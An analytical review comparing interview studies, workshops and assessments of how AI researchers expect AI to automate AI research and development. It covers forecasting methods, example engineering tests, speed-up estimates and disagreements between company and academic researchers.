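Four researchers raised reliability, and two of them expected it to improve substantially within five years. Errors are particularly troublesome in research because they can look like findings. P5 imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper. If the agent reports failure, the researcher can't tell whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake, and must either repeat the experiment or risk abandoning a good idea.

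*Open-ended planning* also came up four times, and again two participants expected substantial improvement. P6 gave the example of a model that scores 75% on a test when the team needs 80%. Nothing is broken, so the agent has to decide for itself what to change. P6 expected such assignments to become much more common and to be harder to automate.

Three participants mentioned *long-context reasoning*, the ability to use a large amount of information at once, and one of them expected it to improve substantially. Companies were then advertising models that could take in millions of tokens (words or parts of words), enough for an entire code repository. P2 objected that a model that can take in that much text can't necessarily use it. For example, a model might accept every file in a project and still miss that a change to one file breaks another.

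Two participants raised *deep reasoning*, and neither expected AI to improve substantially at it. Owen uses the term for abilities such as foreseeing how a design decision will affect other parts of a system, or inventing a useful abstraction. P1 gave the example of finding a way to write programs that express most of what researchers want to do and also suit the design of the chips. P1 found GPT-4's reasoning too shallow for this.

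Two participants mentioned *novelty*, and neither expected models to improve substantially at it. Models have difficulty with tasks that are very different from anything in their training data. P6 pointed out that research on the largest models includes methods that never worked on small models but do work at large scale, so there are few earlier examples to learn from.

All eight researchers expected AI to automate implementation first, though they disagreed about the pace. This is partly explained by the fact that open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty matter most for creating hypotheses and analyzing results. However, the evidence that deep reasoning and novelty would remain obstacles the longest comes from only two researchers each.

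### Obstacles that better AI might not remove

All four participants who discussed reliability said that someone would have to check an unreliable AI's work. An agent might do a four-hour task in minutes, but a researcher would then spend an hour checking the result and, if it was wrong, four hours doing the task by hand. If the agent succeeded half the time, the task would take three hours on average, and the agent would save time as long as it succeeded more than a quarter of the time. If checking took three hours, the agent would have to succeed more than three quarters of the time to save any. P2 had already found that AI-written code contained errors that took time to debug. P2 also said that a human engineer can explain what a piece of code was meant to do, while AI's explanations had less connection to the original intention.

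Two participants thought that researchers need to know their own code. P8 argued that when you're doing something new, writing the code yourself makes you notice every decision, and you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. A more capable agent would not help, because the researcher would still not have made the decisions. But many researchers already manage without writing all the code themselves, such as supervisors who interpret results from their students' code. P8's argument is strongest for early, exploratory work, where the decisions matter most and nobody has yet recorded the reasons for them.

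P8's view also qualifies Owen's account of what participants agreed on. Owen's online summary reports that essentially all of them thought automated engineering would be enough to speed up AI R&D substantially, though they differed over how capable the AI would have to be. The full report, however, describes P8 as particularly sceptical that automating implementation could benefit research at all. This disagreement is about how research works, and better engineering tools alone would not settle it.

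Three participants worried that agents might be technically ready but too expensive to run, in which case laboratories might prefer to use spare compute for experiments and larger models. The concern is greater if the agents run their own experiments, since these need compute too. Participants also said that connecting agents to a laboratory's code and systems would be difficult, but that this problem could probably be solved.

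### What the questions about the working day added

Some of the most useful answers concerned work that outsiders rarely read about. P5 said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large compute clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention. P1 described working out how chips were designed in order to write faster code for them. An AI system that learns mainly from published text may have been trained on thousands of papers about new architectures but very little about this kind of work. Some details do get published, such as when Meta's engineers noticed that training speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips, but a new employee would more likely learn such things from a colleague.

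A survey question about the whole job would miss this work, and standard job descriptions are little better. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) found that the first task listed for computer research scientists in the American occupational database was to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's own list has separate entries for monitoring runs, maintaining clusters and keeping finished models available to users.

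The answers also depended on the participant's role. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those directly involved in large ones described it as a significant challenge. A sample of only graduate students might have left cluster work out of the workflow almost entirely. Seniority mattered too, though Owen's two accounts differ slightly. In the online summary, engineering remained central for all participants even as they became more senior, whereas in the full report it was central in most cases and senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into management. P6 said that people in AI who aren't doing engineering are almost always managing those who are, which could reconcile the two accounts.

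Communication and reading take up time in many of these roles, but Owen did not rate how easily AI could automate them. Six participants discussed the importance of communication, mostly informal conversations within a project, and seven mentioned studying other people's work. P4 described having to catch up on messages because unanswered questions were holding up ongoing projects, a delay that an agent writing code overnight would not shorten.

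## What does asking about a specific evaluation add?

A researcher who expects little from AI in the next five years may think either that AI will still write poor code or that even excellent code would not speed up research much. Both beliefs lead to the same five-year forecast. Owen could find out which one a researcher held by describing a test and asking what would follow if an AI agent passed it.

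### Replacing a model's attention

A language model reads text as a series of tokens. With ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of *L* tokens takes about *L*²/2 comparisons, and a text twice as long takes four times as many. With sparse attention, the model compares each token with at most *k* earlier ones, which takes about *L* × *k* comparisons. For a text of 128,000 tokens and a *k* of 2,048, sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons from about 8.2 billion to about 260 million.

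Engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek made this change to a working model in 2025, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. They added a small component that scores how relevant each earlier token is, and trained it to imitate the model's existing attention while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then limited each token to attending to the 2,048 highest-scoring earlier tokens, and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to help it adapt. They compared the result with its predecessor on a range of benchmarks and found no substantial loss in performance. The change saves less computation than the count of comparisons suggests, because the added component still scores every pair of tokens, though it uses much less computation to do so.

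In the sparse attention test, an agent must go through a similar sequence on a small scale. Owen calls this kind of work a *well-defined experiment* because someone has already decided what to change and what to measure. A poor score would still raise P5's question of whether the method or the agent's code was at fault.

### Fixing a concurrency error

CUDA is a system for programming Nvidia's graphics chips. The chip takes its operations from queues called *streams*. It runs the operations in each stream in order, but operations in different streams can run at the same time and in any order unless the programmer makes one stream wait for another.

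PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*, a page in the documentation of a widely used library for building AI models, gives an example of what can go wrong. A program fills a 100-by-100 table with random numbers in one stream and adds them up in another, but the chip may start adding before the table is full. Adding one line makes the second stream wait, and another stops the chip from reusing the table's memory before the sum is complete.

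The fault is easy to repair but can be hard to find. The program may give the right sum on one run and a wrong one on the next. Programmers often look for errors by forcing the chip to finish each operation before starting another, but here that would make the error disappear. In Owen's debugging test, the agent has to find an error of this kind in a whole machine learning codebase, where the code for the two streams may be far apart.

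Owen chose realistic tests slightly too hard for the AI of 2024. The difficulty matters when the question is "if AI could do this, what would follow?" The question is only about the present if AI can already do the task, and the answer is almost obvious if the task is to solve an open research problem, because an AI that could do that would already be doing research.

### What participants thought would follow

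Five of the eight participants predicted that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments by itself would significantly accelerate AI R&D, and six predicted the same of an agent able to debug. Owen reports that six people in total expected a substantial effect from at least one of the two abilities, so the five who expected it from experiments also expected it from debugging, and the other two participants doubted both.

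Estimates of the time saved on experiments varied widely. P4 said that "60% of my time would be automated", while P8 expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". In a project of 60 working days, P4 would save 36 days and P8 perhaps three.

Some of this gap comes from differences in their work. P4 had spent at least a month implementing and testing versions of sparse attention from the literature, so the test closely matched P4's own job. The two may also have been answering different questions. P8 remarked that "that particular bit of implementation" was not very complex, which suggests that P8 was thinking of sparse attention alone. P4 seems to have imagined an agent that could do such experiments in general. P7 noticed another ambiguity. An experiment might count as well-defined because the agent's training data contain similar examples, or because the agent receives the documentation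 a human researcher would get. P7 thought an agent that needed similar examples would be less useful, because truly new research has few of them.

P3 gave the highest figure for debugging, 70%, but this was a share of coding time only, and it assumed that "everything after the time it doesn't work counts as debugging". If P3 spends half the week coding, debugging in this broad sense takes 35% of the week. An agent that could fix only some of the bugs would save less than that. Other participants were reluctant to estimate debugging time, and six stressed that bugs vary greatly in difficulty. Three thought that help with fairly easy bugs could still make a significant difference. P5, for example, would welcome an agent that suggested the next experiment and wrote patches for simple errors.

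P8 objected that the debugging test was too easy because the error was explicit. The bugs P8 wanted help with raise no error message but produce mathematically wrong results. Concurrency errors can do this too. In PyTorch's example, a sum that starts too early may just come out wrong. P8's objection therefore applies if the program visibly fails, but it would be much weaker if the agent received only a suspicious result.

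All these figures describe hours of work. One participant warned that the effect on research as a whole could be much larger or smaller, and converting hours saved into faster progress requires further assumptions.

### Disagreements about speed and about usefulness

A little probability shows what a conditional question can add. A forecaster's overall estimate has two parts:

> chance of a speed-up = (chance AI passes × chance of a speed-up if it passes) + (chance AI fails × chance of a speed-up if it fails)

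Suppose two researchers each see a 10% chance that AI R&D will speed up greatly within five years, and both think this can't happen unless AI passes the test. One gives AI a 20% chance of passing and a 50% chance of causing a speed-up if it does. The other puts these chances at 80% and 12.5%. A survey that asked only about the speed-up would record the same answer from both. But if AI then passed the test, the first researcher's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's only to 12.5%.

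*CruxBench* (2026) uses the word *crux* for a smaller question whose answer helps people update their beliefs about a larger one. In this example, the test is a crux for the first researcher but barely one for the second.

Owen used the conditional answers to interpret the views of the two pessimists, who doubted that passing the tests would matter much. Owen notes that they may expect AI to improve as fast as the others expect, and "simply disagree that such capabilities would be useful". If so, showing them a better coding agent would not persuade them.

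The interviews give only weak support for this reading. Owen did not plan to ask when AI would pass the tests, so the pessimists' expectations about AI's progress are largely unknown. The limited evidence suggests that they had doubts about that too. According to Owen's online summary, six of the eight were sceptical that AI would reach this level in the near future. The two extreme optimists expected such agents within five years, so the six must include both pessimists.

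Owen's quotations indicate that the pessimists were P1 and P8, and P8 fits the reading better. P1 doubted AI's abilities, for instance calling GPT-4's reasoning too shallow for designing good CUDA code. P1 also thought that agents able to replace researchers might cause a sudden acceleration, so a sufficiently capable agent would presumably change P1's forecast. P8 argued that researchers need to write their own code to understand what they are doing. But P8 also said that an agent able to find silent errors would be "infinitely more useful", so even P8 might have answered differently about a harder test. At most, the interviews show that doubts about usefulness were part of these two people's pessimism.

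The conditional answers are more informative about the other six. Their five-year forecasts differed widely, but all six thought that passing at least one of the tests would have a substantial effect. They therefore seem to disagree mostly about when AI will be able to pass such tests. P4, for example, expected AI mainly to make coding faster, but said that an agent able to do the experiments would automate most of the job. If such an agent appeared early, P4 would have reason to move towards the optimists' forecasts.

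### Asking when as well as what if

Owen could have tested this interpretation of the pessimists by asking when they expected AI to pass the evaluation. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked both questions in another field in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

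The participants also said when they expected AI to do this, and most chose a date after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Their dates were badly wrong, but their conditional estimates were still usable, and the median expert's answers now implied a fivefold increase in risk. The experts might not have accepted 1.5% as their new estimate, though, because someone surprised to see AI pass so early might decide that the test was easier than it looked.

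METR's pilot survey tested several possible cruxes for AI research itself. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the superforecasters' doubts that AI would become that capable. The groups were small, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

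Participants thought they would learn much less from a result on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day each. Many already expected AI to exceed human scores on it by 2027, so seeing that happen would do little to change their forecasts. They expected RE-Bench to become a *saturated evaluation*, a test on which AI scores so high that it no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. One participant also cited Owen's interviews as evidence that novelty and open-ended planning matter for accelerating research, and argued that RE-Bench captures neither well. Owen's two engineering tests have the same weakness, and they would be less useful for this purpose now than when AI's success on them was in doubt.

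Getting the answers before the result is known also makes the result harder to dismiss. The participants in CSET's workshop fell into two camps, and each could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. Those expecting slow progress could say that the tasks AI had mastered were unusually easy to specify and check, while those expecting fast progress could blame AI's failures on poor software tools that engineers would soon improve. A researcher who has already said that a passing agent would automate 60% of the job can still find an excuse later, but will have to explain what has changed.

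### Testing agents and testing people who use AI

Three participants were particularly concerned that tests of agents might not track real automation, because researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. For example, coding assistants could help every researcher get 25% more done while agents still scored zero because none could finish either of Owen's tests.

Five participants suggested measuring researchers' productivity, and participants' preferences between this and testing agents matched their forecasts. The two pessimists argued most strongly for measuring productivity, the two extreme optimists wanted tests of agents, and the others saw advantages in both. This is reasonable, since people who expect AI to remain an assistant will want to measure how much it helps. But a forecaster who picks only one kind of measurement is partly taking sides.

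Owen proposes using both productivity measurements, for assistive tools, and agent tests, to detect rapid automation. P1's distinction between AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them supports this. If the large change comes only when AI replaces researchers, productivity measurements would show a modest, steady gain beforehand and give little warning of the jump. CSET adds that benchmarks tend to give earlier signals than information about how companies use AI, because AI has to be able to do a task before companies can use it for that task.

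One experiment could cover both kinds of use. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI under rules fixed in advance. If the mixed teams do better than AI alone, people are still contributing something. If the rules have people mainly review the AI's work, the improvement suggests that their checking helps, but if people and the AI mostly do separate parts of the job, it is little evidence about checking. Such experiments are expensive because the participants must be skilled researchers, and results from different years are hard to compare when the participants differ.

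### How participants would improve the tests

Participants found several weaknesses in the two tests, and for most of them they also had a remedy:

| Weakness | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| The reasoning is too easy | Use problems of varied difficulty |
| An agent may succeed only on familiar code | Use codebases that are new to it |
| Attention is easy to change without touching the rest of the code | Add tasks that need wider changes, such as a new way of dividing training among chips |
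| Bugs with explicit errors are easier to fix | Include programs that run but give wrong results |
| The bugs may not be typical | Take bugs from real projects |
| The AI may have seen the bugs in training | Find bugs outside the training data |
| Small experiments may become less useful for research | None |
| Bugs may need testing at a large scale | None |

Some of the remedies conflict. Three participants wanted real bugs, but real bugs with published solutions are the ones an AI is most likely to have seen. P7 suggested finding a strange bug on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, and inventing a similar one, but admitted that a model that remembered the original might reuse its solution. The same choice arises in newer tests such as *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for automated CUDA debugging.

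Four participants wanted many variations of each task. P7 called current models "quite brittle" and expected their performance to swing unpredictably from one case to another. Two also wanted to measure reliability, for instance by comparing an agent's best result with its average. An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten on every task will probably look capable if evaluators count only its best run, and poor if they average all ten. Which measure matters depends on how easily a researcher can recognize success. A researcher who can easily test a bug fix can run the agent ten times and keep the fix that works, but when nobody knows an experiment's correct result, it is hard to tell which run was good.

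P5 suggested splitting the sparse attention test into perhaps 15 steps, such as writing the code, running the right experiments and choosing the training settings, and grading each one. Suppose an agent has to complete all 15 steps in a row and can't recover from a failure. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it will finish the task about 4% of the time. At 90% per step it will finish about 21% of the time, and at 95% about 46%. Evaluators who recorded only whether the agent finished would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, while grades for each step would show steady improvement. But P5 did not want to require the agent to complete the steps in sequence. An agent that does well on separate steps may still fail when it has to build on its own earlier work, so evaluators would need to report both the step grades and whether the agent can finish the whole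 task.

Participants also proposed new tasks. Three participants would prioritize work that takes up a lot of researchers' time and may be fairly easy to automate, such as watching training runs (P1) or reproducing intermittent errors (P5). P5 also pointed out that neither test covered creating and selecting training data, which takes considerable research effort. Tests of such work could show when AI is about to start saving researchers many hours.

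Two participants suggested tasks that might still slow research after AI had automated the easier work. P6 proposed asking an agent to improve a model with no obvious faults, or showing the agent an error message and asking what to do next. P7 suggested having an agent predict from small experiments how a system would behave at a larger scale, and testing how it handles obstacles such as a software library that won't install. These tasks are closer to the month-long projects that changed the forecasts of METR's superforecasters, but they are harder to score because there may be many good ways to proceed.

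P8 would first track how researchers spend their time and then look for the problems that take up most of it. This could keep evaluators from choosing tasks just because they are easy to describe and grade. For example, two participants stressed the importance of organizing training across many machines, but nobody proposed a concrete test for it.

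## How have other interview studies put the question, and what did they find?

Owen asked researchers what would change if an AI agent could do one kind of engineering task, while the research group Forethought asked what would change if AI could do the whole job. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They had to imagine that 30 AI copies of each person at their company had taken over the work. A copy has the same skills as the person it replaces but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 30 × 30 = 900 times as much thinking for research. The compute for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional compute.

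If an interview assumes full automation, the only question left is what else limits research. But the scenario is unrealistic. One participant thought it highly unlikely that AI would match people in everything except speed, because it would probably be much better at some tasks and worse at others.

The interviewer first asked participants to pick a big project they had worked on, ideally one that improved AI's capabilities and took at least a month. Participants estimated how long the project would have taken in the scenario and said what would have kept it from going even faster. The interviewer then asked how quickly the whole field would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years. A real project gives people something specific to remember, as in Hoffman's interviews about recent cases, but it is an imperfect guide to the field because a laboratory's progress also depends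 on which projects it chooses.

Whenever a participant named an obstacle, the interviewer asked whether abundant AI labour could get around it. The script also lists four possible gains to raise with anyone who mentions compute: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments, and better sharing of staff and chips among teams. It has no matching list of obstacles, only a prompt for the interviewer to ask whether the participant can think of more. This imbalance may have nudged the estimates upwards.

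### Why compute was the main limit

Most of the five said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not speed things up enormously. Another could list many possible improvements, from model architecture to the choice of training data, but said testing them would still take compute.

Extra labour would help most with small experiments. Writing the code is a large part of the work in these, so copies that write it very quickly could test many more ideas. Large runs would gain less, because teams usually remove the bugs at a small scale first. The benefit also depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. One participant gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3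 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on the smallest models could have dropped a very useful method.

Participants disagreed about how much compute a team could save by planning its experiments better. One participant's gut reaction was that near-optimal experiments aren't "that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If one experiment in a hundred yields most of the progress, a team that could identify it beforehand would save nearly all the compute it spends on the other 99.

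The word "bug" also needed explaining. It can mean a coding error, but one participant's broader definition included experiments that answer a misguided question. Estimates of the gain from bug-free experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold, and different definitions may explain part of that range.

Some participants questioned whether the limits in the scenario would hold. One expected a company short of compute to have some of its AI workers earn money to buy more of it. Adding workers could also slow a project down, as sometimes happens with people, if the AI copies spend their time reviewing one another's code. But another participant thought copies of a single model might coordinate better than people do, which would remove some of the delays of a large company.

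### What the five sets of estimates imply

Forethought's main result is that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster in the scenario. Its appendix gives each person's estimates, so readers can check where the range comes from. The multiplier for the field is the number of years some amount of progress would normally take, divided by the number it would take in the scenario.

| Researcher | Speed-up of own project | Progress of the whole field | Multiplier |
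|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.5 |
| | | 10 years' worth in 4–5 years | 2–2.5 |
| | | 30 years' worth in 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11 times (conservative) | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years | 10 |
| | | 10 years' worth in 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 3 |
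| | | 10 years' worth in 1–2 years | 5–10 |

The lowest multiplier is 1.5, slightly below the headline range. The highest is 20, and nobody else went above 10. Researcher 3 answered for 60 years' worth of progress and Researcher 2 for five, so the gap between 3.3 and 20 may not be a disagreement about the same thing.

Researcher 1's and Researcher 5's multipliers rise with the horizon, while Researcher 4's falls. The contrast is sharper between the first three years' worth of progress and the next seven years' worth. Researcher 4 expected the first three to take 0.3 years and the next seven to take another 2.7 to 3.7 years, so the pace drops from 10 times normal to between 1.9 and 2.6 times. Researcher 1 expected the first three to take 2 years and the next seven to take another 2 to 3, so the pace rises from 1.5 times normal to between 2.3 and 3.5 times.

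Both patterns have plausible explanations. One participant thought that once the AI workers had made the easier advances, further ones would be harder to find without more compute. The scenario adds to this difficulty because it fits ten years' worth of progress into three, with only three years' growth in compute. Another participant expected a breakthrough within 3 to 10 years comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would encourage exploratory work, which AI workers could speed up a great deal. Forethought doesn't say which of the numbered researchers made these remarks.

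Other answers are hard to reconcile. Researcher 3 estimated that better allocation of staff and compute alone would make the entire project 10 to 100 times faster, but gave a conservative estimate of 8 to 11 times for all the scenario's advantages combined. Researcher 3 also saw a chance that the eight-month project would take only 2 to 7 days, which is roughly 35 to 120 times faster and fits the allocation estimate better. The conservative estimate alone doesn't show how uncertain Researcher 3 was.

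Researcher 5 expected three years' worth of progress in one year and ten years' worth in "1 or 2 years". If ten years' worth took only one year, the last seven years' worth would take no time. This researcher also thought that each of the four gains on the interviewer's list would be small. Even if all four applied to a whole project and multiplied together, the project would go only about 1.5 times as fast, yet the same researcher expected the field to go three to ten times as fast. Faster coding and better ideas, which aren't on the list, might explain the difference. An interviewer who read the answers back, as the SRI manual recommends, could have asked about this.

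These inconsistencies make any single multiplier a weak basis for a forecast. Still, none of the five expected 900 times as much thinking to bring anything close to 900 times as much progress.

### Asking about the route to automation

Forethought skipped the years between today's assistants and full automation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) covers those years through interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. The team invited 182 people, so about one in seven took part. It found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. It also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.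 Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies (defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four had left such a company. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 main questions, or about four minutes per question at most. After an opening question about the participant's own research, the interviewer asked how AI would accelerate AI R&D, whether this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and which milestones would show that it was happening. The remaining questions covered what companies would do with such systems, the risks, and possible regulation. None of the 14 questions covered the participant's working day, which Owen's participants spent up to 20 minutes discussing.

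Two choices in the protocol could have affected the answers. First, the interviewer asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a year, and described it to those who hadn't. This gave everyone the same reference point, but it put a vivid example in their minds just before the questions about an intelligence explosion. Second, participants were asked about a broad category, AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which could cover a good coding assistant as well as a complete replacement for the staff. A prediction that such systems will arrive soon therefore means little unless the participant says what the systems will do.

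Participants' descriptions were more informative than the label. Seventeen described a similar progression, which the paper divides into three stages. In the first, AI tools make researchers faster but people still have to oversee everything. In the second, AI handles parts of the research by itself while people set the direction. In the third, AI carries out complete research cycles. The first two stages are not clearly distinct. The paper illustrates both with quotes from the same company researcher, who imagined coding five times as fast in the first and "three to five times my speed" in the second.

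Field later suggested a clearer boundary for the last stage in the essay *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (August 2026). In this definition, the stage begins when results improve if people stop overseeing the work. A company could test this by giving similar projects to AI with and without human supervision. Crossing the boundary would also give the company more reason to stop supervising, since supervision would then worsen results as well as take time.

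### Ideas, execution and milestones

Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Owen's participants made much the same distinction a year earlier. Field and colleagues' participants also disagreed about what makes ideas hard to automate. Many said that AI lacked creativity or "research taste", but two argued that AI can produce any number of ideas and that the difficulty is validation, or telling the good ideas from the bad.

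The difference matters for a forecast because fixing a lack of creativity might require a new kind of model, while a problem with validation could partly be a problem of compute, since a company that can run more experiments can test more ideas. A PhD student gave a reason to think neither would be easy to fix. The student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, that experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the valuable ones, and that machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data instead of what is exceptional.

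Twelve of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, and data in five. Compute was more prominent in Forethought's interviews, but Forethought had asked what would still be scarce if there were no shortage of labour.

The interviewer also asked which observations would change participants' minds, and 22 transcripts contain an answer. Some milestones are specific enough to check. A professor proposed that a model write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch. A PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a nonprofit said they would take notice if AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with very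 little human help, even if it couldn't do so reliably. Some participants gave milestones that are less useful as warnings, such as "researchers are not needed anymore", because automation would already have happened by then.

The most popular measure came from METR, which tracks the length of tasks an AI agent can complete by itself, measured by the time a person would need. A company researcher assumed that this length doubles every four months, and thought that AI might need five more doublings to reach 40-hour tasks. Five doublings multiply the length by 32, so the starting length was about an hour and a quarter, and AI would reach 40 hours after 20 months, in spring 2027. Field's essay gives an average doubling time of six months since 2019, which would move the date to early 2028. Such dates are easy to check, but they depend heavily on which part of the trend the researcher extends.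 Field adds that the trend is getting harder to measure, because it is difficult to build a collection of tasks that take people several days.

Field writes that AI has passed some of the milestones since the interviews, such as top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The timing is less clear, because a company researcher cited AI's results in "the recent IMO" as evidence during an interview. The result can't count as a successful forecast by participants who already knew it.

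### Why company and academic researchers disagreed

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company researcher who thought the change would probably be gradual and that people were wrong to imagine a sudden event.

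Both sides had explanations for the split. A former company employee said people inside had watched progress overturn one sceptical argument after another. Company researchers also thought academics had less freedom to discuss the subject, and one suggested that doing so could cost them funding. Academics partly agreed. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticize seems not to know enough, and a PhD student said colleagues might deride anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptical participants said companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Some company researchers added that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company.

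An interviewer could help distinguish these explanations by asking participants when they came to their present view and what prompted it. Researchers should become less sceptical after joining a company if experience there changes their minds, but should already have held their view if believers choose to join. Former employees are also a useful comparison, since they have had the inside experience but have since left. Their views on the path to automation were mixed, which counts a little against the idea that inside experience convinces everyone, although there were only four of them.

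The charge of exaggeration applies more to company announcements than to these interviews, because anonymous opinions do little to help a company raise money. But people can sincerely adopt the views common at their workplace. Participants generally reported that their colleagues shared their views, so seven company researchers may offer fewer than seven independent judgements.

Field's essay makes the interviewees sound more united than the paper does. According to the essay, they "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible". In the paper, two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, so forecasters should use the paper's counts.

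### What a group discussion can do

Experts in a workshop can explain their disagreements to each other, which they can't do when an interviewer meets them one at a time. In a workshop, for example, Forethought's Researcher 1 could ask why Researcher 3 expects a speed-up many times larger. CSET held a closed-door workshop over a day and a half in July 2025 with AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from companies, government, universities and civil society.

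The participants agreed that frontier companies were already using their best models to build better ones. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it, though they differed widely on how likely it was. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI did in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. A company employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made.

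The discussions repeatedly went wrong because people had different pictures of automation in mind. CSET describes four, and a simple example shows how they differ. Suppose AI can do 90% of today's research work almost instantly:

- **Explosion.** Faster research soon produces AI that can do the remaining 10%, after which progress keeps accelerating.
- **Fizzle.** AI also goes on to automate more and more of the work, but each further improvement takes so much more effort or compute that progress levels off.
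- **Amdahl's law.** People still have to do the remaining 10%, so research can go at most ten times as fast. The name comes from a rule in computing about the slowest part of a system.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress starts to require new kinds of work that AI can't do, so people remain central even if research moves very fast.

The wording of an interview can favour one of these pictures. Forethought's scenario excludes the last two, because the AI copies can do everything that staff do at a computer. Owen's question about time saved fits Amdahl's law best, because it covers only the hours that would be saved on today's tasks. The interviewer would also need to ask participants who picture an expanding pie what they would do with those hours.

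Workshop participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. Some thought it obvious that AI able to do AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Others expected such AI to need costly data from each new field, and to depend on slow trial and error in fields such as materials science. If the second group is right, AI companies could automate their own research well before AI has a large effect on research elsewhere.

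CSET doubted that new data would settle the main dispute in advance, but it identified evidence that bears on parts of it. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI automates the old ones, that supports the expanding pie view. If AI gets better at learning new tasks from little data as AI research becomes more automated, its abilities are more likely to spread to other fields. How quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to setting a research strategy, could also indicate how near full automation is. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the last two steps.

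The workshop report identifies three indicators as especially valuable and especially feasible to collect: AI's ability to complete long tasks, measurements of the pace of AI R&D, and researchers' own impressions. CSET warns that impressions can mislead, but thinks researchers can say which parts of the work still need people and how their collaboration with AI is changing. Repeated interviews about researchers' working days would provide this information and show whether new kinds of work were appearing.

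Once participants in a group meeting have heard one another, they can no longer give independent opinions. Some may also keep unpopular opinions to themselves. The PhD student who feared seeming like a crackpot could speak freely to an interviewer, but might not have in front of senior colleagues. CSET also reports broad agreement and disagreement without counting who held which view. But meeting in a group does let people who disagree work out together exactly where they differ. Discussions at the workshop led people from both camps to write a joint article on what they had in common, which separate interviews could not have produced.

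### Interviews inside a company

The most recent study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used interviews to help interpret Anthropic's internal data. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's benchmark scores, compute, staffing and use of AI. The team also interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

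METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace comes mainly from benchmark scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The interviews could cover things that a benchmark score from October could hardly show. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but that researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

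Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about how well the interviews matched the data. METR could at least make that comparison, whereas Owen, Forethought, and Field and colleagues had no internal records to check their participants' accounts against.

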